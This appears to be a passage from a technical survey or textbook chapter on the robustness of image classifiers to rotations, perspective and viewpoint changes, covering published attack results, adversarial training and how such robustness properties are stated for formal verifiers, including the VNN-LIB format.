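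Rotation, skewing, scaling and shifting are all affine transformations. They keep parallel lines parallel and distort every part of the picture in the same way. A camera that turns to one side does not, as anyone can see from railway tracks that seem to meet in the distance. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the more general mapping that perspective requires. A homography sends the original point $(u_0, v_0)$ to

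$$u = \frac{h_{11}u_0 + h_{12}v_0 + h_{13}}{h_{31}u_0 + h_{32}v_0 + h_{33}}, \qquad v = \frac{h_{21}u_0 + h_{22}v_0 + h_{23}}{h_{31}u_0 + h_{32}v_0 + h_{33}}.$$

The nine numbers $h_{ij}$ form a 3 by 3 matrix $H$. If $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ are both zero, the denominator is the same everywhere and the mapping is affine, as it is for skewing. Otherwise the denominator varies across the picture, which enlarges some parts and shrinks others. A camera turning left or right has a nonzero $h_{31}$. (Rolling the camera around the line it points along only rotates the picture, so that movement is affine.)

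For a camera that both turns and moves while photographing a flat surface, the matrix is

$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}.$$

Here $K$ contains the focal length and the image centre, $R$ is the camera's rotation and $t$ is its movement. The vector $n$ gives the direction that the surface faces, and $d$ is the surface's distance from the camera. The formula works for flat surfaces such as road signs and runway markings. It fails for scenes with depth, because when the camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them. If the camera only rotates, $t$ is zero and the terms describing the surface drop out, so the formula works for any scene.

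### A camera turned by five degrees

For a sideways turn by an angle $\psi$, Durand and colleagues give the original point that each output pixel needs. With the image centre at $(x_c, y_c)$ and a focal length of $f$ pixels, it is

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}, \qquad v_0 = y_c + \frac{f\,(v-y_c)}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}.$$

Take a 32-pixel image with its centre at (16, 16), a focal length of 32 pixels and a turn of 5 degrees. For output pixel (24, 24), the shared denominator is 32 × 0.9962 − 8 × 0.0872 = 31.18. The numerator for $u_0$ is 32 × 0.0872 + 8 × 0.9962 = 10.76, so

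$$u_0 = 16 + 32 \times \frac{10.76}{31.18} \approx 27.0, \qquad v_0 = 16 + \frac{32 \times 8}{31.18} \approx 24.2.$$

Two more pixels in the same row show how the effect varies:

| Output pixel | Matching point in the original |
|---|---|
| (8, 24) | (10.9, 23.9) |
| (16, 24) | (18.8, 24.0) |
| (24, 24) | (27.0, 24.2) |

The eight columns left of the centre cover 7.9 columns of the original, while the eight to the right cover 8.2, so the left side is slightly stretched and the right side slightly squeezed. An affine transformation could not do both. At this angle, however, the uneven stretching is only a fraction of a pixel, and most of the change is a sideways shift of about three columns.

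About a tenth of the output columns, along the right-hand edge, correspond to points outside the original frame. A real camera would capture new scenery there, but a program simulating the turn has to fill the area with made-up pixels. Experiments with simulated turns therefore partly test how a classifier reacts to these pixels.

### Small rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size, which was 3 pixels in each direction for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Their strongest attack tried every combination of 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 versions of each image. A network counted as correct on an image only if it classified every version correctly.

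| How the attacker chose the transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Even a single random transformation reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by almost a third. Rotation did more damage than shifting. On CIFAR-10, the grid attack reduced accuracy to 66.2% with shifts alone and to 24.7% with rotations alone. The true figures may be lower, because the grid leaves gaps of 2 degrees between angles and, on ImageNet, 12 pixels between shifts.

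These transformations cut off corners and leave black triangles, so the networks might have failed because part of the object was missing. To check this, the group put a wide black border around every picture, so that nothing could leave the frame, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. The grid attack still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content cannot explain the failures.

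When the group combined PGD noise with rotations and shifts, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the losses each attack caused alone. This suggests that the two attacks exploit largely different weaknesses, since otherwise adding the second would have caused few new errors.

Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier studies that fooled networks by skewing, scaling and rotating images, though they did not test skewing themselves. They trace the first results of this kind to 2015, when Fawzi and Frossard computed the smallest transformation that would fool a network on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

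### Moving the camera around an object

Rotating a photograph cannot show an object from a new side, so researchers usually test changes of viewpoint by rendering three-dimensional models. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and showed the images to Inception v3. The network recognised 83% of ordinary views. When the objects were placed and oriented at random, the network was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object.

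The 3.09% figure exaggerates the problem, because many random poses would be hard for people too. In some, the object is several times further away than in the ordinary views, and in others it is too close to fit in the frame. A better test started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees of rotation, depending on the axis, or a sideways movement of 2 pixels. However, the starting poses came from the same random sample, so many were already unusual and may have been close to failure.

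The group also reported that 99.9% of poses that fooled Inception v3 with high confidence fooled AlexNet too. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses anyway. The transfer rate to YOLOv3, a network that also locates objects, was 75.5%, but the group gave no base rate for comparison.

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) answered the objection that the poses were unfamiliar. They rendered about half a million training images of objects in 11 categories, choosing the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view at random from fixed ranges. Their attack stayed within those ranges. It began with a correctly classified image, tried a batch of nearby camera settings and moved the search towards those that worked best.

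For 71% of the images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, the attack found a small camera change that caused an error. These changes averaged 1.83% of the permitted range. For three vision transformers, the rate was about 85%, with even smaller changes. A network designed to ignore shifts within the picture still failed in 53% of cases. Changing only the lights caused errors in the ResNet-18 in 42% of cases and required larger changes, averaging 6.5%.

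Unfamiliar camera angles cannot explain these errors, since training covered the same ranges as the attack. But the networks were not very accurate to start with. The ResNet-18 correctly classified 75% of new images of its training objects, and the three transformers 58% to 64%. When a quarter or more of views already produce errors, a correctly classified view is likely to have a misclassified one nearby. The group also found small viewpoint changes that fooled CLIP on ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. The CLIP results are individual examples, with no success rate reported.

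Most objects have no ready-made three-dimensional model, so the attack ViewFool builds a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns from photographs how an object looks from any direction. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes how ViewFool then searches for a distribution of misleading viewpoints, using an entropy term to reward a wide spread. The spread matters because a real camera is unlikely to be at one exact position but may well be somewhere within a range of misleading ones.

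### Why gradients get stuck

In the table of rotation attacks above, 200 gradient steps did no better than one random transformation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gradient attacks easily beat random search when the attack adds pixel noise instead.

The number of values an attacker can change explains much of the difference. An attacker adding noise can change thousands of values, and some combination of changes will nearly always raise the loss. An attacker who can change only one angle and two shifts may reach a point where every small change lowers the loss, even though the loss is much higher at an angle ten degrees away. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many such low peaks. On MNIST they also found large flat regions, where an attacker can't use the slope to find a higher loss. The angles that fooled a network often formed several separate intervals,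 with correctly classified angles in between.

Interpolation adds a further problem because it makes slopes change abruptly at the original pixel positions, which is where every attack that starts from the unaltered image begins. If three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, sampling slightly to either side of the middle one gives a lower value, because both neighbours are darker. But the average slope across the three pixels, (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1 per pixel, wrongly predicts a brighter value on the right.

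In *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, Bounja and Sakat (2026) showed that these kinks also cause errors in predictions about combined transformations. A rotation may move one part of the picture to the left while a shift moves it back to the right, so the two effects cancel there. Measuring each effect separately and adding them up misses this cancellation. When Bounja and Sakat used a formula for the joint effect to choose transformations, they changed a CIFAR-10 network's answer 51 times, compared with 41 times when they measured the effects separately. Measuring small joint changes directly was slightly better than the formula at predicting label changes on ImageNet-style pictures, but it took more computation.

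With so few parameters, the attacker can search the whole range. Testing a grid of 775 combinations takes little compute, whereas trying only two values for each color channel of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image would mean testing $2^{3072}$ combinations. Gradients can still help once a broad search has found a good starting point. When Alcorn and colleagues tried to make the network give a particular wrong label, random search succeeded in 78% of attempts. Success rose to 92% when they took the best pose from an initial random sample and improved it using gradients estimated from small changes in pose.

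*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, August 2026) found the same weakness outside classification, in a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The attack rotated the image, as if the aircraft were rolling, and succeeded if the estimate was more than 1,000 metres wrong. On 100 images, a gradient attack did no better than random search at finding angles that caused such errors, and it did worse when it could also change the contrast.

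The most successful method was GeoRobust, a global search that uses no gradients. It tests the midpoint of each interval of angles and keeps subdividing the intervals that look most promising, assuming that the error cannot change arbitrarily fast with the angle. When the search could vary both rotation and contrast, the median error it found passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. The gradient attack levelled off at around 500 metres.

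GeoRobust also narrowed the search to less than 20% of the original range within ten iterations. This does not prove that the rest of the range is safe. The method works without a known limit on how fast the error can change, so an interval that looks harmless at its midpoint can still contain an angle near its edge that fools the classifier.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have learned from far more pictures than the networks above. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 openly available models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They applied 49 kinds of image change, including rotation, shearing and perspective. Their main results cover nine of the models, which correctly answered between 85% and 91% of a sample of 869 multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark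 when the images were unaltered.

Turning a picture upside down lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 10.3 percentage points on average. At the highest strength, only upsampling (enlarging a picture by interpolation), elastic distortion and zoom blur lowered it more. Strong rotation, shearing and perspective changes must therefore each have lowered it by less than 10.3 points on average. The largest drop for any single model was 34 points. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

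These figures are much better than those for the CIFAR-10 network under attack, but the two tests are not equivalent. Saxena and colleagues applied one fixed version of each change to each image and did not search for the worst angle. In the older experiments, one random transformation did far less damage than a search over a full grid. Flipping a picture can also change the correct answer to a question about left and right, or make text unreadable, so some of the lost points may not be errors in the sense used here.

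Changes of viewpoint still cause large failures in related tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports that most vision-language models became substantially worse at judging how far a task had progressed when the example and the new picture came from different camera angles. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of models that control robots directly from camera images, in which moving the camera cut the success rate from over 90% to below 30%. Neither task is classification, and a robot must locate objects as well as identify them, so these results do not establish that labelling accuracy would drop by a similar amount.

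### Noise that survives a moving camera

Camera movement can also protect a classifier, because it often disrupts crafted noise. Suppose the noise alternates between +8 and −8 levels from one pixel to the next. A sideways shift of half a pixel averages each neighbouring pair, which cancels the noise. A shift of a whole pixel keeps the noise at full strength but moves it away from the weights it was designed for. For the linear cat classifier from earlier, if neighbouring weights are unrelated, this would typically reduce the noise's effect on the margin from 4.8 to about 0.087, the same as for random noise. The noise keeps more of its effect on convolutional networks, because they process a shifted picture in much the same way as the original.

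In 2017 this fragility suggested that adversarial examples might not matter much for real cameras. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by optimising the noise over many views at once. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] < \varepsilon.$$

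Here $T$ is a chosen distribution of transformations, $c$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants and $d$ measures the visible difference between two pictures. At each step the program applies new random transformations to the current image, averages the resulting gradients and uses the average to update the pixels. Gradients work well here because the attacker is again changing thousands of pixel values. The noise only has to work under randomly drawn transformations, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the worst angle.

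For flat images, the group combined rotations of up to 22.5 degrees with random noise and changes in scale, position and brightness. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label for 96.4% of new random transformations.

They then applied the method to the surface colours of three-dimensional objects. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of points on the surface pattern, so the gradient is easy to calculate. With 10 objects and 20 target labels for each, the average success rate over random poses was 83.4%. They had two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, printed and took 100 photographs of each from different positions. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in only 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in 10. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every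 time.

Covering more views requires stronger noise. By the group's measure of colour difference per pixel, the changes to the three-dimensional objects were about a hundred times as large as those to the flat images, and some were noticeable. The attack is also not guaranteed to work for transformations outside the chosen distribution. But it undermines defences that randomly rotate or resize an image before classifying it, because the attacker can include those transformations in $T$.

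### Training against transformations

The obvious defence is data augmentation, rotating and shifting the training images at random. Adversarial training goes further by choosing harmful transformations. Searching a full grid of transformations for every image would be too slow, so Engstrom and colleagues drew 10 at random for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training. They also tried having the network classify several slightly transformed copies of each test image and give the most common answer.

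| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random transformations | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst of 10, with voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

On MNIST, training on random transformations alone raised accuracy under the grid attack from 26.0% to 95.8%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Training on the worst of 10 random transformations worked much better there and, unlike adversarial training against noise, did not lower accuracy on clean images. Voting is less reliable on its own. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it lowered clean accuracy to 80.4% and raised accuracy under attack only to 7.9%.

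Some of what the networks learned applied only to images with black corners. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on random transformations with black filling, had 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack that also used black filling. When the attack filled the corners with mirrored content instead, accuracy fell to 40.6%. Training with both kinds of filling largely closed the gap, with 57.0% accuracy under the black-filled attack and 52.6% under the mirrored one.

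Training a network against noise does not protect it from rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, a noise-trained network scored 6.0% under the grid attack, little better than the ordinary network's 2.8%. On MNIST, noise training reduced the score from 26.0% to 1.2%.

Classifiers are hard to protect against changes of viewpoint when the objects were not in the training set. Alcorn and colleagues added misleading poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training images. Its error rate on new random poses fell from 99.7% to 6.7% for the same objects, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% for seven others. The network had learned those particular objects rather than how objects in general look from unusual angles, though 30 objects are very few to learn that from.

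In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) use an attack that learns several clusters of misleading viewpoints for an object, and they train the classifier on views from all the clusters. They report that this made several kinds of classifier significantly more robust to changes of viewpoint.

Madan and colleagues had less success with retraining, although they tried it only on artificial 100-dimensional points, not images. They added 20,000 adversarial examples to 100,000 training points, and their search still found an error near every correctly classified point.

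Recent gains in robustness on ordinary ImageNet networks are small. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. Average accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and by 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.30 points. These averages do not measure either network's accuracy against an attacker who searches for the worst angle.

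## Stating the property that a verifier must check

A search can miss a misleading camera angle, so ruling one out requires a verifier, a program that tries either to prove a stated property or to find a counterexample. The property must be stated mathematically, and no such statement exists for labelling pictures as a person would. *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of stop signs. A formal definition would have to capture every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who had one could program it directly, without machine learning. The paper proposes using a second neural network in place of the missing definition, which makes any proof only as reliable as that network. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses vision-language models for similar reasons.

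Most verification research addresses a narrower property called local robustness. It applies to one image at a time and requires only that the classifier give the same answer for every variant in a stated set.

### Local robustness for noise and for transformations

Write $F(x)$ for the class that the network gives to image $x$. For noise, the variants are the images in a norm ball:

$$\forall x' \in [0,1]^n:\quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x).$$

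For a geometric transformation, let $T_\kappa(x)$ be the image that the transformation produces with parameters $\kappa$, and let $B$ be the permitted range of those parameters. The property becomes

$$\forall \kappa \in B:\quad F(T_\kappa(x)) = F(x).$$

Here $\kappa$ might be a single skew factor between −0.2 and 0.2, or six numbers that describe how a camera turns and moves. The formulas look alike, but the sets differ greatly in shape. A norm ball around a CIFAR-10 image extends in all 3,072 dimensions of the image space, while the skewed versions of one image form a curve in that space.

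Neither formula includes the true label, so a network that classifies a cat as "dog" throughout the ball is still locally robust at that picture. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the network also classifies it correctly.

### Regions, manipulations and steps

Huang and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover camera angle, scratches, weather and lighting as well as noise. In their framework, the user chooses a region and a set of manipulations. The region, described in the first section, contains images that should all have the same class as the original. The manipulations are operations that change an image, such as a shift in camera angle.

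*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* defines safety in two ways. A network is safe for an image and a region if it assigns the same class to every point in the region. It is safe with respect to a set of manipulations if the class never changes as they are applied one after another, in any possible order, until the result leaves the region. Each such chain is called a ladder, and the steps of all the ladders together must cover the whole region.

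Checking ladders takes finitely many operations, whereas a region can contain infinitely many points. If the whole region is safe, every ladder is safe too, but safe ladders don't guarantee a safe region, because a step may jump over an error. Suppose a program rotates a picture in steps of two degrees, and the network classifies it as "stop sign" at both four and six degrees. The network may still classify it as "speed limit" at five.

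Huang and colleagues rule this out by requiring minimal manipulations. A manipulation is minimal if every stopping point within the step has the same class as at least one of the step's ends. Checking the ends is therefore enough to detect any change of class within a minimal step.

Their smallest experiment shows what happens without this condition. They trained a network to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, then checked a square of side 2 around one point. The network assigned the same class to the centre and the eight surrounding points, so it passed the check, although the square contained points of the other class. Finer steps in the first hidden layer exposed the error.

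For 8-bit images, one grey level is a natural smallest step, but there are far too many combinations to check one by one. Under a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives about $10^{3780}$ images. Angles have no smallest unit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical and instead refine the steps layer by layer.

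### What DLV checked

The paper's tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), implements a much narrower version of the framework. It selects the pixels or internal activations furthest from their layer's average. In the image experiments, it then divides these into groups of five and assumes that the groups act independently. For each selected value, a manipulation adds a fixed amount, subtracts it, or leaves the value unchanged. The paper's definitions and motivation include turning a camera, skewing a picture and drawing a scratch, but DLV has no manipulations for these changes and the paper does not test them.

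Within these limits, DLV was good at finding errors. It found misclassified versions of 52.3% of 500 MNIST digits when it could change at most 75 activations in the first hidden layer, and of 98% of them when it could change 450. On German road signs, it took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30 with 79% confidence.

The verdicts of "safe" are weaker. For VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, DLV changed the classification of one street sign to a birdhouse by altering 6,346 activations in the second layer. Its verdict of "safe" for another street sign was based on only 20,000 activations, or 0.6% of the 3.2 million in that layer. That verdict also depends on the groups being independent and the steps being fine enough, neither of which DLV established. Huang and colleagues add that the computation needed for verification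 grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes verification impractical for larger images.

### Four ways to include camera angle and skewing

A property that covers changes in camera angle or skewing requires choosing a set of images. Every set leaves out some harmless images or includes irrelevant ones.

| Set of images | Harmless images it leaves out | Irrelevant images it lets in |
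|---|---|---|
| Norm ball large enough to hold the transformed pictures | None of the intended ones | Heavy noise, blends of pictures, other classes |
| Exact set from angle or skew parameters | Changes without a parameter, such as lighting; for a moving camera, true views of scenes with depth | Pictures with artificial borders or slight blur |
| Set from a learned generative model | Variations that the model did not learn | Blurred or unrealistic pictures that it generates |
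| Views from a 3D scene model | Objects, surfaces and lighting missing from the model | Rendering errors |

The shifted stripes from the earlier section are the extreme case for norm balls, since an $L_\infty$ ball that contains them contains every possible image. Giving each pixel its own range, from the lowest to the highest value it takes at any permitted angle, produces a tighter set. But the pixels can then vary independently, so the set includes images that combine one pixel from the view at one degree with its neighbour from the view at nine. For stripes one pixel wide and shifts of up to one pixel, every range runs from black to white, and the set again contains every possible image. Durand and colleagues point out that such loose sets make it impossible to prove robustness even where it holds.

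The parameter set contains no such mixtures, because one value of $\kappa$ fixes all the pixels at once. It is the obvious choice for skewing, but for a moving camera it is exact only for flat surfaces with nothing in front of them.

Changes such as a new hairstyle or an unseen side of an object have no convenient formula. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) uses a latent variable model to learn such variation from data. The model's encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder turns a code back into a picture. A set of codes then stands for a set of pictures. The set can be the line between the codes of two photographs of the same object in different poses, a range of values for one number that the model has learned to associate with a change such as shear, or a small box around one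 code.

Earlier methods passed the whole set of codes through the decoder and then the classifier, which is slow. Hanspal and Lomuscio attach an invertible encoder partway through the classifier. The verifier starts from the set of codes, maps it through the encoder's inverse to the classifier's internal features, and passes those features through only the remaining layers. For a classifier of 128 by 128 pixel faces, the older method with its largest decoder proved none of 100 properties and left 79 undecided. The new method proved 95 or 96, depending on where they attached the encoder. For a ResNet-18 that classifies traffic signs, it verified 94 to 96 of 100 lines between differently posed signs, taking two to four seconds for each.

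This faster proof covers only the last few layers, and nothing guarantees that the earlier layers map a newly photographed, skewed sign to a point inside the chosen set. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that their sets may be incomplete and recommend them mainly for changes that are hard to define mathematically. Their counterexamples also don't always fool the classifier once decoded into actual pictures. For traffic signs 85% still did, but only 34% did for faces. A further local search repaired the rest of the faces and about half of the remaining signs.

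Skewing can be written as a formula, but one benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses a generative model that has learned to skew digits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this model produces sheared digits and feeds them to an MNIST classifier. A proof on this benchmark covers every digit that the generative model can produce from the stated codes, which may not include every skewed digit that the formula would produce.

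The competition also includes MetaRoom, which projects dense point clouds of indoor scenes into camera images and so handles depth correctly. But the benchmark then reduces the views to a separate range for each pixel, which again allows mixtures of different views. Its camera movements are also tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. With the focal length of 32 pixels used earlier, a turn of that size shifts the picture by about a seven-thousandth of a pixel. No real camera mount is that steady, so a proof for this range has almost no practical meaning by itself.

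### Choosing the range

The range should come from how people will use the system. Engineers call the stated conditions of use the operational design domain, and Durand and colleagues take their camera perturbations from it. For a car, these conditions might be a camera shake of a few degrees and the distances at which the car has to read a sign.

Physical units matter here because the same camera movement shifts a nearby sign more pixels than a distant one. When a camera faces a sign directly and moves sideways by $t$, the sign shifts by $ft/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $d$ is the distance to the sign. With a focal length of 32 pixels, moving the camera half a metre shifts a sign 10 metres away by 1.6 pixels, but a sign 50 metres away by only 0.3. A limit of two pixels would therefore correspond to a different set of camera positions depending on the sign's distance.

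The true label must also stay the same across the whole range. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a road-sign arrow that points straight ahead points right after a quarter turn. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout such a range is wrong for part of it, so a proof that its answer never changes would certify an error. Camera turns must also be limited to keep the object in view. In the 32-pixel example, a turn of about 27 degrees moves the centre of the original picture to the edge of the frame. Beyond that, most of a centred object is out of view.

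The property must also specify how to fill the borders that a transformation leaves empty. Durand and colleagues fill them with black in some pictures to make the transformation visible, and note that other fillings look more realistic. The choice affects what a proof covers, because networks trained on black corners did much worse when mirrored content filled the gaps. If a larger photograph is available, a program can transform it and then crop it, so that real scenery fills the frame.

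Finally, separate proofs do not add up. Suppose a verifier proves that a picture keeps its class when the camera turns by up to five degrees, and again when it rolls by up to five degrees. In the square of possible combinations, those proofs cover only two lines that cross in the middle. Covering the rest takes a property with both parameters. If noise also matters, the property has to include it:

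$$\forall \kappa \in B,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad F(T_\kappa(x)+\delta) = F(x).$$

The pixel values must again stay between 0 and 1. Checking noise and rotation together is worth the extra work because attacks that combined them did roughly as much damage as the sum of what each did alone.

### What the VNN-LIB format can express

Most verifiers read their properties from files in a shared format called VNN-LIB. The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained models. A VNN-LIB file states the conditions that a counterexample must meet, and the verifier either finds one or proves that none exists.

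Take the four-pixel image from the first section, with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.03 and a network with three classes, of which number 0 is correct. After a line that gives the version, the file would look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,4])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.17) (<= X[0,0] 0.23)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.47) (<= X[0,1] 0.53)))
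(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 0.67) (<= X[0,2] 0.73)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 0.87) (<= X[0,3] 0.93)))
(assert (or  (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The last line requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. A CIFAR-10 property has the same form, with 3,072 ranges and nine alternatives in the last line.

This example uses version 2.0, set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, May 2026). Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so tools accepted slightly different files. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output. The new version allows several networks in one file, each with several inputs and outputs, and allows conditions on values inside a network. A file can also state that two networks are the same model, which makes it possible to compare the model's answers to two different inputs.

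A file can still only add, subtract, multiply and compare numbers and join conditions with "and" and "or". It has no division, sine or cosine, and its only variables are values that belong to a network. A rotation angle can therefore be a variable only if some network takes it as an input. Ladner and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose designers faced the same limitation and built the sines and cosines into the network.

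In version 2.0, a property about camera angle could refer to two separate networks. One would take the angle and produce the transformed picture, and the other would be the classifier that people deploy. The file would then require each input pixel of the classifier to equal the matching output pixel of the first network. Before version 2.0, researchers had to merge the two into one model, so the model they verified was not the one in use.

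The format also requires users to state how precisely the verifier should treat arithmetic. Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many verifiers treat the numbers as exact, so a proof can fail to hold on the real machine. A file that declares its values as "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat them as exact. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 file. The tools could read most of these files and used version 1.0 for the rest.

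### Whether norm-ball certificates are worth having

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue against the objection that certifying robustness to small pixel changes may be wasted effort because such changes are a narrow part of what can go wrong. They address the criticisms that the threat model is too weak, because real attackers do not restrict themselves to a norm ball, and too strong, because it gives the attacker full control over every pixel. Companies also deploy models without this protection, and few use certified defences.

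They reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, because a network that fails on invisible noise relies on patterns that no person would accept as a reason for the label. They also argue that general similarity between images cannot be specified formally. Using a second network to judge similarity would not help, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. A certificate also holds against every attack within the ball, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it ends the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence.

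They also argue that the mathematics developed for norm balls can carry over to the parameters of a transformation, such as the angle of rotation. A set of rotated images is not a norm ball, but the set of permitted angles is an interval. Later work by Durand and colleagues supports this argument. They compute limits on each pixel as a function of the camera's position and pass them to an existing verifier, which they had to adapt only to accept limits of that form.

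Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that training for norm-ball robustness can improve robustness to other changes. This is a much weaker general argument for certificates than the minimum-requirement argument, since noise training made an MNIST network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts in the 2017 experiments on spatial robustness. But the minimum-requirement argument is also limited because it assumes that every image in the ball has the same true label, which is plausible for tiny changes but false for many MNIST digits at a perturbation limit of 0.4.

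The promise to end the cycle of broken defences also depends on correct software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that bounds how fast a network's scores can change, the kind of method Mangal and colleagues consider most promising. The mathematics behind the certificates was sound, but a bug in the program made the computed bounds far too small for some networks. The researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 test images that the certifier had declared robust, at an $L_2$ distance of up to 1.58. Someone could exploit the bug by publishing a model that appears to come with a strong guarantee but does not protect the people who rely on it.

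The other practical objection is that verification can take too long. The designer of one VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark ran 60,000 robustness checks on six networks trained to be easy to certify, and 2,994 were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. According to the benchmark's description, better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees in reasonable time. Mangal and colleagues had anticipated this problem and recommended building fast, approximate checks into training rather than applying slow, exact ones afterwards.

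A norm-ball certificate is therefore useful where small disturbances are a realistic threat and are certain not to change the image's true label, but it is not evidence that the classifier is robust to changes in camera angle.

### Pictures outside the test set

Local robustness is a property of a single image. Boetius and Leue (2023) object in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that proofs around known images guarantee nothing for inputs that are not close to them, and that a deployed network will almost certainly receive such inputs.

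If new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, the certified accuracy on the test set estimates the certified accuracy on new ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence for 10,000 test images, but only within about 14 points for 100. The estimate gives the share of new pictures that are likely to be safe but doesn't identify which ones. It also no longer holds if the camera, the weather or the road signs differ from those in the test set.

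Boetius and Leue study global properties instead, which cover all inputs. Plain robustness cannot hold for all inputs if a classifier uses more than one class, because two images just either side of a class boundary get different answers however small the allowed change. A useful global property has to make an exception for images near a boundary, for instance by applying only where the network is confident.

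Another option is to run the verifier on every picture that arrives and withhold the answer if the proof fails. Mangal and colleagues show that this works for norm balls. If an attacker changes a picture by at most $\varepsilon$, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered version, so a proof around the altered version covers the original too. The network therefore gives both the same class, though that class may be wrong.

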